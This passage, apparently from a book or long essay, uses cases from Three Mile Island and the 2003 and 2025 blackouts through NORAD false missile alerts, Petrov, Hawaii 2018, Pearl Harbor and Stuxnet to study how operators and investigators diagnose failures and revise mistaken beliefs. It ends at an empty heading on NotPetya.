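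That belief also predated the accident. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island described an incident in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open there too, the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection pumps. Nothing serious happened, because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, but they disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. The manufacturer and the regulator therefore had good evidence 18 months before the accident that the level was not a reliable measure of the water, while Zewe's crew knew only what their training had taught them.

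### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio company whose operators had no working alarms, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had too many. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the company's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14, apparently because it had stalled on a single alarm while new ones piled up behind it. The system had no alarm for its own failure. The rest of the computer system went on collecting correct data and sending it to neighbouring organisations.

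This is a *silent alarm failure*, which is dangerous because operators treat the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. FirstEnergy's operators never announced a diagnosis, but they acted on the belief that their own grid was in order.

The company's computer staff knew about only part of the problem. The main server running the alarms failed at 14:41, and its programs moved automatically to a backup, but the alarm program was still stalled. The backup failed at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed everything. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. FirstEnergy said that the staff learned of the alarm problem only at 15:42.

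Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines serving the Cleveland area failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, each after touching a tree. Power shifted to the remaining lines and overloaded some of them. The operators heard about much of this by telephone.

| Time | What callers reported | FirstEnergy's response |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility: a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected | Had seen nothing at its own end |
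| 15:19 | AEP: equipment at the site confirmed the disconnection | No alarms, so no problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power plants: voltage spikes | A local fault or "somebody else's problem" |
| 15:45 | AEP: the shared line was out and others were overloaded | Recognised that the shared line was out |
| 15:56 | PJM, a regional grid coordinator: another FirstEnergy line was overloaded | "AEP must have lost some major stuff" |

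One minute after the second call, AEP dismissed the readings from its own equipment as a "fluke" and looked for a fault in other devices. AEP was right about the line but doubted its own evidence because FirstEnergy was confident.

FirstEnergy's screens would have shown no alarm whether AEP was wrong about the line failure or the alarm system was dead, so the lack of an alarm didn't favour either explanation. The operators had to judge which was more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alarms are dead on one day in 1,000, that a neighbour wrongly reports a failure on one day in 100, and that real line failures are routine on hot afternoons. After one call, a false report is ten times more likely than dead alarms. Two independent false reports would occur on the same day only once in 10,000 days, so after a second call from another source, dead alarms are ten times more likely. The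 first call was fairly easy to dismiss, but by 15:35 FirstEnergy had heard from a utility and two power plants.

This reasoning works only if somebody puts the calls together. The task force found that the operators rarely shared such clues with each other. One worked across the hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they had no systematic briefing at shift changes. Here too there was a fresh observer, a technician arriving for the three o'clock shift at a substation, who noticed that a computer terminal there was dead and called the control room at 14:36. But the technician could see only the terminal, and nobody connected the call with the other clues.

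The operators could have checked AEP's reports against their own system, which still held correct data on which circuit breakers were open and would have shown a line out of service from 15:05. They did so only after the shared line had gone out of service for good. At 15:42 one operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". Three minutes later the shift supervisor told a manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. Even then they did not declare an emergency, and at 15:56 they still thought the main problem was at AEP.

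Counting from the alarm failure, the time to evidence was 18 minutes. The time to doubt was another 19 minutes, ending at 14:51, when the operators discussed AEP's first call and were concerned that they had seen no sign of the disconnection. The time to revision was another 54 minutes, if the supervisor's warning counts as a revision. Most of the delay at Three Mile Island came before anyone is known to have questioned the valve, whereas someone at FirstEnergy was uneasy quite early but let the matter drop because nothing on the screens supported the concern.

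The delay mattered because the grid could still have been saved. At 16:05:57 a fourth high-voltage line disconnected, and the failure spread across the north-east within minutes. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected would have prevented the spread. It is less certain that FirstEnergy could have done this in the 20 minutes after its supervisor's warning, because it had no automatic scheme for cutting off customers and could disconnect few of them by remote control.

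### Settling the cause of the 2003 blackout

That evening, Canadian officials publicly blamed lightning and then a fire in the United States, while the New York governor's office suspected a line in Canada. On 15 August President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien ordered an investigation by a joint task force. Ministers from both countries chaired it, and officials from both staffed its three working groups, on the electric system, nuclear plants and security. As a result, neither government had to accept an account written entirely by the other.

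The Canadian nuclear group found that Canada's nuclear plants had neither triggered the blackout nor helped it spread. The security group examined the worms and viruses then circulating on the internet, along with reported claims of responsibility by al-Qaeda. It found no evidence that malicious software or malicious people had contributed. But people who suspected a computer problem were partly right, because the alarm failure was a software fault.

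Heavily loaded power lines heat up, stretch and sag, so investigators had to determine whether the lines had touched trees because FirstEnergy had overloaded them or because the trees were too tall. The first line failed while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load, which largely ruled out overloading as the cause of that failure. Devices on the line had recorded a pattern typical of a short circuit through a tree, and the investigators used the recordings to locate the spot. There they found a felled tree with burn marks more than 35 feet up. Its remains measured 42 feet, with parts missing, and the line hung at about 46 and a half feet.

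At the second site, a tree-trimming crew saw the contact happen, although it first reported the wrong line to FirstEnergy, which added to the confusion. Because the burn marks could have been old, the investigators checked the outage records for 2001 to 2003. They found no earlier lasting failure of these lines known to involve trees, which made the marks much better evidence of contact that afternoon.

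The task force published its findings on 19 November 2003, 97 days after the blackout. The next day, Shepard reported in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (2003) that investigators had named plant shutdowns and FirstEnergy's overburdened grid as the primary cause. In its final report in April 2004, the task force listed more violations of the reliability rules but said that no later comment or analysis had changed its conclusions.

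Evidence about the Canadian claim of a fire at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant emerged very quickly, but it is still unknown when anyone in the Canadian government first doubted the claim. The joint findings took just over three months, which is quick for a failure that crossed a border and involved dozens of companies.

A correct technical explanation can still be incomplete. The North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry body that set the grid's operating standards, objected to explanations that ended with a failed alarm program or an overgrown tree. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), it wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". The council traced the causes to what people and organisations had decided or failed to do. That criticism is fair if the aim is to prevent the next blackout, but someone still had to establish that a tree had contacted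 the line.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The Iberian grid's final collapse on 28 April 2025 was too fast for anyone in a control room to diagnose. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary for journalists, gives the sequence. At 12:32:57 solar and wind plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

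The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before led to a blackout on this scale in Europe. Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that does no useful work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. When a generator that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, which can make other generators disconnect to prevent damage.

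According to ENTSO-E, several things had left Spain exposed to this. The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30, and the flow of power had begun to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations, but this reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, though not yet beyond its normal range. Low voltage during the oscillations had also required operators to disconnect some of the shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and because staff had to switch them by hand, there was no time to connect the rest.

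Power plants also did too little to control the voltage. Many renewable plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional plants were required to control voltage but fell short, and they faced no financial consequence. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected. The automatic defences cut off customers, which works when a grid is short of power but could not stop a rise in voltage.

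### The early claims against the reports

The early explanations, an atmospheric effect and a cyberattack, did not last. Portugal's grid operator disowned the first, and Spain's, Red Eléctrica, ruled out the second. ENTSO-E's outline of the causes does not include an atmospheric effect. The Spanish government's report, published on 17 June 2025, blamed excessive voltage and found no sign of a cyberattack. It criticised Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few plants able to control the voltage, and some of those plants for failing to control it. Red Eléctrica rejected its share of the criticism.

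ENTSO-E's panel then published a record of the facts in October 2025 and left the root causes for later, as WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2025) explains. The final report followed on 20 March 2026. Publishing facts before causes lets outsiders check the record before anyone has a conclusion to defend, and it leaves investigators with less to retract. But it also meant that for months there was no official European explanation to counter the rumours.

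The claim that Spain had too much solar power has proved harder to settle, partly because it can mean two things. If it means that a grid with so much solar power is bound to fail, the panel's findings count against it. Conventional plants also failed to hold the voltage, some equipment that could have lowered it was disconnected, and ENTSO-E describes the remedies as already technically feasible. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). If the claim means that Spain had added solar plants without requiring them to help control the voltage, the findings largely support it.

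The political argument continues because both sides can quote the same findings. *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), in the South African newspaper The Citizen, reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Spain's left-wing government and some experts rejected the claim that these policies had made the grid vulnerable. A year after the blackout, the UK Energy Research Centre was still correcting what it called "armchair engineers". Its *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) denies that the collapse came from too much renewable energy or a lack of *inertia*, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in the grid's frequency.

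Only some of the three intervals apply here. The government dismissed the cyberattack theory after sixteen days. For the solar theory, the government's report came after 50 days and the panel's final account after 326. The solar theory has no time to doubt or time to revision because the government never adopted it. The commentators and politicians who hold it have no duty to issue a correction.

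Responsibility is also unsettled. ENTSO-E left liability to the national authorities, and its panel named no single root cause, so Red Eléctrica and the power plants' owners can still blame each other. ENTSO-E also did not guarantee the accuracy of the data, which came from many companies. The panel's two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not touched, and several of its findings, such as those about the hand-switched reactors, are uncomfortable for Spain's operator. These facts ease the concern that the panel would be lenient toward grid operators because it included people from the Spanish and Portuguese ones.

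## False missile warnings that were overturned in minutes

FirstEnergy's operators trusted screens that showed no alarms while the grid was failing. Officers who watch for nuclear attack have several times seen missiles on their screens that nobody had launched. They had less time than the operators, because a Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could take much less. They still rejected the false warnings described here within minutes.

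### Two kinds of sensor

American warnings went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Satellites scanned for the heat of burning rocket engines, and ground radars could track any missiles a few minutes later. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and described it as a critical feature of the system. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket engine to a heat sensor but produces no radar echo, so each kind of sensor can independently check the other.

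Bayes' rule shows how much the check is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, that a sensor gives one false alarm per thousand hours, and that it almost never misses an attack. After one alarm, the odds of a real attack are

$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{1/1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

or about 0.1 percent. What happens next depends on the second sensor. The right-hand column below repeats the sum for a crisis in which an attack is 100 times likelier.

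| Second sensor | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | 0.1% | 9% |
| Independent, also gives an alarm | 50% | 99% |
| Independent, stays silent, would miss 1% of attacks | 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 0.1% |
| Gives an alarm, but a faulty part shared with the first sensor causes all the false alarms | 0.1% | 9% |
| Gives an alarm, and a shared part causes one false alarm in ten | 1% | 50% |

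A second alarm caused by the same faulty part is no further evidence of an attack. Even if the shared part causes only a tenth of the false alarms, two alarms in calm times mean a 1 percent chance of attack, compared with 50 percent if the alarms were independent. A radar that detects nothing is evidence against an attack only once a missile would have come into its view.

The officers had plenty of practice assessing warnings. When a sensor reported something that might threaten North America, duty officers at four command posts held a *missile display conference* by telephone. They held 78 of these conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, about one every four days, besides thousands of routine conferences. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in senior officers. Nobody had ever convened a *missile attack conference*, which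 would have included the president.

### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. NORAD's computers sent the same picture to the Pentagon's command centre and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, so the agreement among the three command posts did little to confirm the warning. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

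In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded defence secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. The apparent attack was a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively rejected the warning in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

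Finding the cause took much longer, and NORAD never fully succeeded. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already told Carter in November that a new rule on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. On 5 March 1980, during a test of a new radar not yet in service, NORAD's system mistook a simulated target for a real one and NORAD convened a missile display conference, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). The officers handled the event correctly, but it showed that Brown's assurance had been too broad.

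The press, briefed by the Pentagon, reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software for testing the computers had somehow sent its data to the live display. But Robert Gates, who had worked at the White House, repeated the tape story in a 1996 memoir, and UPI (2019) still described the event as a "missile launch drill". The tape story gave people a simple cause, and, as with the fictional warehouse fire, the correction offered no equally simple one to replace it.

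### Why the June 1980 fault came back

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were doubtful. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first display. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

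According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers disbelieved the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference largely to close the matter and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, the conference also triggered the launch of an airborne command post in the Pacific, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first display.

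The false numbers came from messages that checked whether NORAD's lines to the other command posts were open. NORAD sent these messages constantly, in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared them randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so NORAD could not see the false numbers it was sending. The fault had already appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and NORAD had begun to investigate it.

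The error recurred on 6 June because NORAD had not yet found the faulty part and was looking for it on the live system. Budura (1980) reports in *3/6 June False Indications* that NORAD analysed its recordings, installed a software trap for the error, and returned its computers to their 3 June set-up. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD hoped this would reproduce the error. The error did appear, but the trap did not immediately identify it, and false numbers again reached SAC and the Pentagon. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

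Engineers blamed the chip, but some doubt remained a month later, in July, when Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. The officers had rejected the alarm twice, each time within minutes, before anyone knew its cause. They could do so because the evidence on whether missiles were coming did not depend on knowing what was wrong with the computer.

### Petrov's five missiles

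On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet missile-warning satellite system. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, and relations with the United States were tense. The computer reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, but Petrov judged the warning false.

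Physics Today recounts the reasons Petrov later gave. He expected an American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles, and he doubted the satellite system. He trusted the ground radars more, and they showed nothing, but they could not have detected a missile until minutes after its launch, so at first this was no evidence either way. Petrov had to rely on the small number of missiles. If a real attack would open with so few only once in 100 times, while false alarms usually show only a few, seeing five missiles lowers the chance of an attack about as much as a second sensor showing nothing. That assumes Petrov knew what an American attack would look like. A single accidental launch, for example, would not have matched his expectation.

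Sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds caused the false alarm, and a computer program should have filtered it out, RFE/RL reports. Petrov's superiors first praised his decision and later reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. An officer who expects a reprimand has less reason to report that the system is wrong.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

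The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018 took much longer to withdraw, although the people who sent it learned of the mistake almost at once. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at the state's emergency agency began an unannounced drill by calling the day shift and pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command. The recording played over the phone included "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". The other officers understood that it was a drill, but the one at the alert terminal later wrote that it had seemed real, and at 8:07 sent a missile alert to phones and broadcasters across the state.

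The software had prompted the officer to confirm the alert, but this was not an independent check, because the same officer who had misunderstood answered the prompt. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since nobody else shared the mistake.

All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018) reproduces the timeline drawn up by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator:

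| Time | Action by the emergency agency |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Sends the alert |
| 8:09 | Tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:10 | Tells Pacific Command and the Honolulu police that there is no missile |
| 8:20 | Posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Decides which type of official message to use for a correction |
| 8:31 | Begins to create the message |
| 8:45 | Sends it to phones and broadcasters |

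The agency recognized that the alert was false in about three minutes, but the public waited 38 minutes for a correction through the system that had carried the alert. The drill checklist had no procedure for issuing a correction. According to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), people would have had 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and the arrival of a North Korean missile, so by 8:45 they could have worked out that none was coming.

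Officials also got the cause wrong, at first saying that an employee had pushed the wrong button in a menu (TheBlaze, *Remember the false missile alert in Hawaii*, 2018). Seventeen days after the alert, the FCC reported that the employee had chosen the live alert on purpose, believing the threat was real (MPR News, 2018). The evidence for that belief was mainly the employee's own statement. If the FCC was right, a clearer menu alone would not have prevented the alert, but a different drill recording might have. In April the FCC recommended dropping "This is not a drill" from exercises (KALW, *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert*, 2018).

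### Did the organisations learn?

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, takes a pessimistic view of the American record and tests two theories. High-reliability theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if they use backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. On this view, even a safeguard can cause an accident by adding complexity, as NORAD's line-checking messages did.

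Sagan argued that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 supported the pessimists. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his case, officers rejected the warnings in calm conditions and might have gone further if Soviet missile tests or a political crisis had coincided with them. He also argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, when the faults were signs of deeper problems in the system's design, and that they persuaded themselves the system was foolproof. His book, as quoted in Milan (2016), *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, concludes that the organisations did better than anyone "should have reasonably expected". It attributes the problems to limits on how safe any organisation can be, rather than to incompetence.

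Documents from the time support part of this. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, and its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that month of a "complacency" about false alerts. The crisis column of the table above also supports Sagan's point about luck, since the chance of attack after a single alarm is 0.1 percent in calm times but 9 percent in a crisis.

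In their 1980 report, Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had worked, because trained people recognised the computer's error before anyone did anything irreversible. A defence consultant writing in Warrior Maven relies on their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, noting that no missile attack conference had ever met. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) find fault with both normal accident theory and high reliability theory, and consider the first too pessimistic about what engineers can do.

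The repairs went well beyond replacing a chip, which also counts against the claim that the organisations learned little. NORAD had launched fighters in November 1979 but did not do so in June 1980. It later changed its line-checking messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and installed a screen showing what it sent to other command posts. It also built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress. SAC stopped putting crews on alert at any sign of missiles and began to wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the data or the sensors reported directly. False events had still not stopped by the time of a later GAO audit, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, but Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote in 1993 that warning failures after 1980 had not triggered alert measures.

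Sagan's criticism therefore fits the months after November 1979 better than those after June 1980. NORAD dealt with the test data but left the misleading message format in place until a chip failure exposed it. It is harder to settle what would have happened during a crisis, because all four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 took place outside one.

### The radar contact before Pearl Harbor

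Officers who are ready to disbelieve alarms can also dismiss a real one. Shortly after 7:00 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, detected a very large group of aircraft about 130 miles away, using a radar at Opana Point on the north coast of Oahu, Hawaii. Lockard telephoned the Army's information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler told him not to worry about it. Tyler thought the aircraft were American B-17 bombers due from California that morning. The radar had detected the first wave of the Japanese attack, which reached Pearl Harbor shortly before 8:00.

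Tyler's explanation was plausible, since bombers were due from roughly the same direction and a radar contact did not show whose aircraft they were. The contact's size was better evidence, because the operators had never seen one so large and only about a dozen bombers were expected. Accounts differ on how clearly Tyler heard how large it was. Nobody asked how many aircraft the radar showed, or checked where the bombers were. The Navy had a separate warning from the destroyer *Ward*, which shortly before 7:00 had reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Neither service connected the two reports in time.

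The two-sensor rule has a milder form of the same risk. With the invented figures used earlier, one sensor gives a false alarm about every six weeks, while two independent sensors give one at the same time about once in 114 years. But if each sensor misses 1 percent of attacks, requiring both to agree means missing about 2 percent. Waiting for the radar also uses up several of the few minutes officers have.

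Repeated false alarms make the risk worse. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had handled the June errors well could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data. After the Hawaii alert, Fowlkes told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018) that such false alerts damage trust in real warnings.

In 1980, SAC's practice of starting bomber engines on weak evidence made it safer to doubt a warning. The practice protected the bombers if the warning was real, and the crews could shut the engines down if it was false. The bombers could attack only after a further order. But a precaution can look like preparation for war to the other side. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert with one of their own, an American defence official would not rule it out.

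## Stuxnet and NotPetya: attacks that were taken for something else

The false missile warnings came from accidents: test data on a live system, a faulty chip, and sunlight on clouds. A saboteur, by contrast, wants the victim to believe something false and can often choose what evidence the victim sees. If the saboteur makes the instruments show the same readings with or without sabotage, the victim can't use them to detect it. Extra instruments don't help if the saboteur controls those too.

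Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, kept signs of sabotage from appearing on the plant's screens. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, showed its victims a false explanation of the attack.

### Broken centrifuges and normal readings

Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, tall tubes that spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Iran connected 164 of them in each *cascade*, which passes the gas from one group of machines to the next. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German control-system consultant Ralph Langner, calls Iran's model an obsolete design that its engineers never managed to run reliably. They accepted constant breakages and built new centrifuges faster than the old ones crashed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, a protection system closed its valves, and its dot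 on the monitoring screen turned from green to grey. Press photographs from President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit show a screen with two grey dots, which nobody had bothered to hide.

In such a plant, a broken centrifuge is weak evidence of any particular cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cascade loses two machines in a normal month and three in a month of sabotage. A typical month of sabotage would then raise the odds of sabotage by a factor of only 1.24, and raising them 20-fold would take about 14 months. If the saboteurs broke 20 extra machines in one month, that would rule out normal wear, although the engineers might still blame a bad batch of parts.

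Langner thinks the attackers deliberately stayed below that level. The early version of Stuxnet, which somebody submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, attacked the protection system. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, describes the attack step by step. The code ran on the industrial controllers that operated the valves and first waited for the process to become steady, which could take about 30 days. It then recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds and replayed them during the attack. Meanwhile it closed valves on most of the centrifuges in up to six cascades, while gas kept flowing in. The pressure could reach five times its normal level, enough to damage the machines and perhaps turn the gas solid. After about two hours the code ended the attack and began waiting again.

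The replayed readings reached the automatic alarms as well as the operators. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the alarms had failed, but operators could still find correct data in the computer system. At Natanz, every display that depended on the infected controllers showed false readings.

Langner argues from the same code that the attackers wanted to avoid a catastrophe. The code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, which would have been unnecessary if the attackers had aimed to destroy them all. Destroying hundreds at once would also have prompted an investigation, and Iran's engineers could have found the cause fairly easily. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) likewise concluded that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

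In 2009 the attackers switched to targeting the centrifuges' motors. The later version of the code sped the centrifuges up to 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes. The stress in the wall of a spinning tube grows with the square of its speed, so the increase raised the stress by about 80 percent. About a month later the code slowed the machines almost to a stop and brought them back up, taking them through speeds at which the tubes vibrate and can break.

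Many accounts say that this version also replayed recorded readings, but Langner points out that only the valve attack did so. The motor attack suspended the normal control program, so the controller's memory kept the last normal speed, and any display that read from that memory would have shown it. Staff would have seen normal readings in both cases, but the motor attack was easier to discover because an infected monitoring computer contacted the controllers every five seconds. Langner's team noticed this traffic within hours in its laboratory.

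Langner believes that, even without instruments, experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound came directly from the machines, so the attackers could not falsify it.

Iran has published little about what its engineers believed, so their first diagnosis must be inferred from the attack's design and the plant's history. They probably blamed poor parts or their own workmanship. On 29 November 2010, three years after the first known sample of Stuxnet, Ahmadinejad said that enemies had used software to cause problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The delay may not reflect lock-in, because nobody outside Iran knows when the engineers got good evidence. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had run no tests of its own in 2010 and had followed Langner's publications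 instead.

### From espionage to the right target

VirusBlokAda, a little-known security company in Belarus, discovered the later version in June 2010. Symantec began work on 13 July and, when announcing *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), described a journey of "surprises, wrong turns". Several analysts at first suspected industrial espionage. The malware searched for Siemens software used to run industrial plants, could open that software's databases, and sent information about infected computers to the attackers. All of these features would be useful both for stealing plant designs and for choosing a target to sabotage.

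In August Symantec reported that Stuxnet also rewrote the programs on industrial controllers. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its final goal as rewriting these programs and hiding the changes from the equipment's operator. Copying a design does not require altering the machine, and altering it risks discovery, so the rewriting was much more likely if the purpose was sabotage than if it was espionage.

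Most infected computers were in Iran, and in September Langner publicly suggested that the target was the nuclear power station at Bushehr, whose opening had been delayed. That month the German computer-security expert Frank Rieger argued that it was the enrichment plant at Natanz. The targeted equipment distinguished between the two sites, which the number of infections in Iran could not do. In November Symantec reported that the code looked for devices driving motors at 807 to 1,210 hertz, or roughly 48,000 to 73,000 revolutions a minute. Enrichment centrifuges run in that range, and a power station has little use for such speeds.

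McDonald and colleagues later found that the code in the 2007 sample was written for machines arranged in 15 stages, rising from 2 machines in the first stage to 24 in the tenth and then falling to 4. The total is 164, the size of an Iranian cascade. The code also accepted only equipment labels that named a module (a group of cascades) from A21 to A28, and public descriptions of Natanz mentioned modules A24, A26 and A28.

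Early theories about Stuxnet's target nevertheless persisted. Langner recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe that Iran's nuclear programme was the target. In February 2011, three months after Symantec's finding about the motors, the summary of *W32. Stuxnet dossier* still described the target as probably in Iran, "such as a gas pipeline or power plant". This wording may have been left over from an earlier edition, but people who read only the summary would have learned the old theory.

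Langner also had to revise his account twice. His team first assumed that the valve attack and the motor attack ran together, with one disabling the plant's protection while the other broke the rotors, but they found nothing in the code that coordinated them. They then assumed that the simple motor attack had come first, since weapons usually develop from simple to complex. The 2007 sample showed the opposite order. These revisions were easy for Langner to make, because he had no plant to defend and other researchers were examining the same code. Langner (2011) noted that Symantec had verified his November 2010 finding of prerecorded readings, and complained that it had not credited him. Langner and Symantec still disagreed about one group of valves. Symantec thought they shut off the stages, while Langner thought they relieved excess pressure.

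Langner thinks Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz because contractors carried it to their other clients on laptops and memory sticks. A popular explanation is that a programming error let it escape after an infected controller passed it to an engineer's laptop. Langner argues that this was impossible, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that spread the program.

None of this identified the attackers. Langner inferred from the code that they must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, which few organisations besides governments could have done. The public attribution to the United States and Israel rests mainly on David Sanger's New York Times report of 1 June 2012, which cited anonymous officials.

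### Doubts about the damage

There is less evidence that Stuxnet wrecked Natanz than its fame suggests. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and in December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security suggested that Stuxnet might have destroyed them. Langner says the outcome is unclear, since nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (Langner Communications, 2017) includes a list of related events, with a title noting that they may have nothing to do with Stuxnet.

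McDonald and colleagues say it is unknown whether the valve attack succeeded. They placed Stuxnet's milestones on a chart of uranium production at Natanz and pointed to dips in output, but centrifuges there had broken down before anyone sabotaged them. Hindsight bias makes it tempting for people who know about Stuxnet to blame it for every dip.

The change of method in 2009 is also ambiguous. It may mean that the valve attack had achieved too little, but Langner allows that somebody may simply have wanted to try something new. In summer 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner considers it beyond dispute that Stuxnet neither destroyed a substantial number of centrifuges nor significantly reduced production, but he estimates that it delayed Iran by two years. Both can be true if the main effect was to waste engineers' time and shorten the machines'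 lives, but such a delay is hard to measure.

### NotPetya's ransom note

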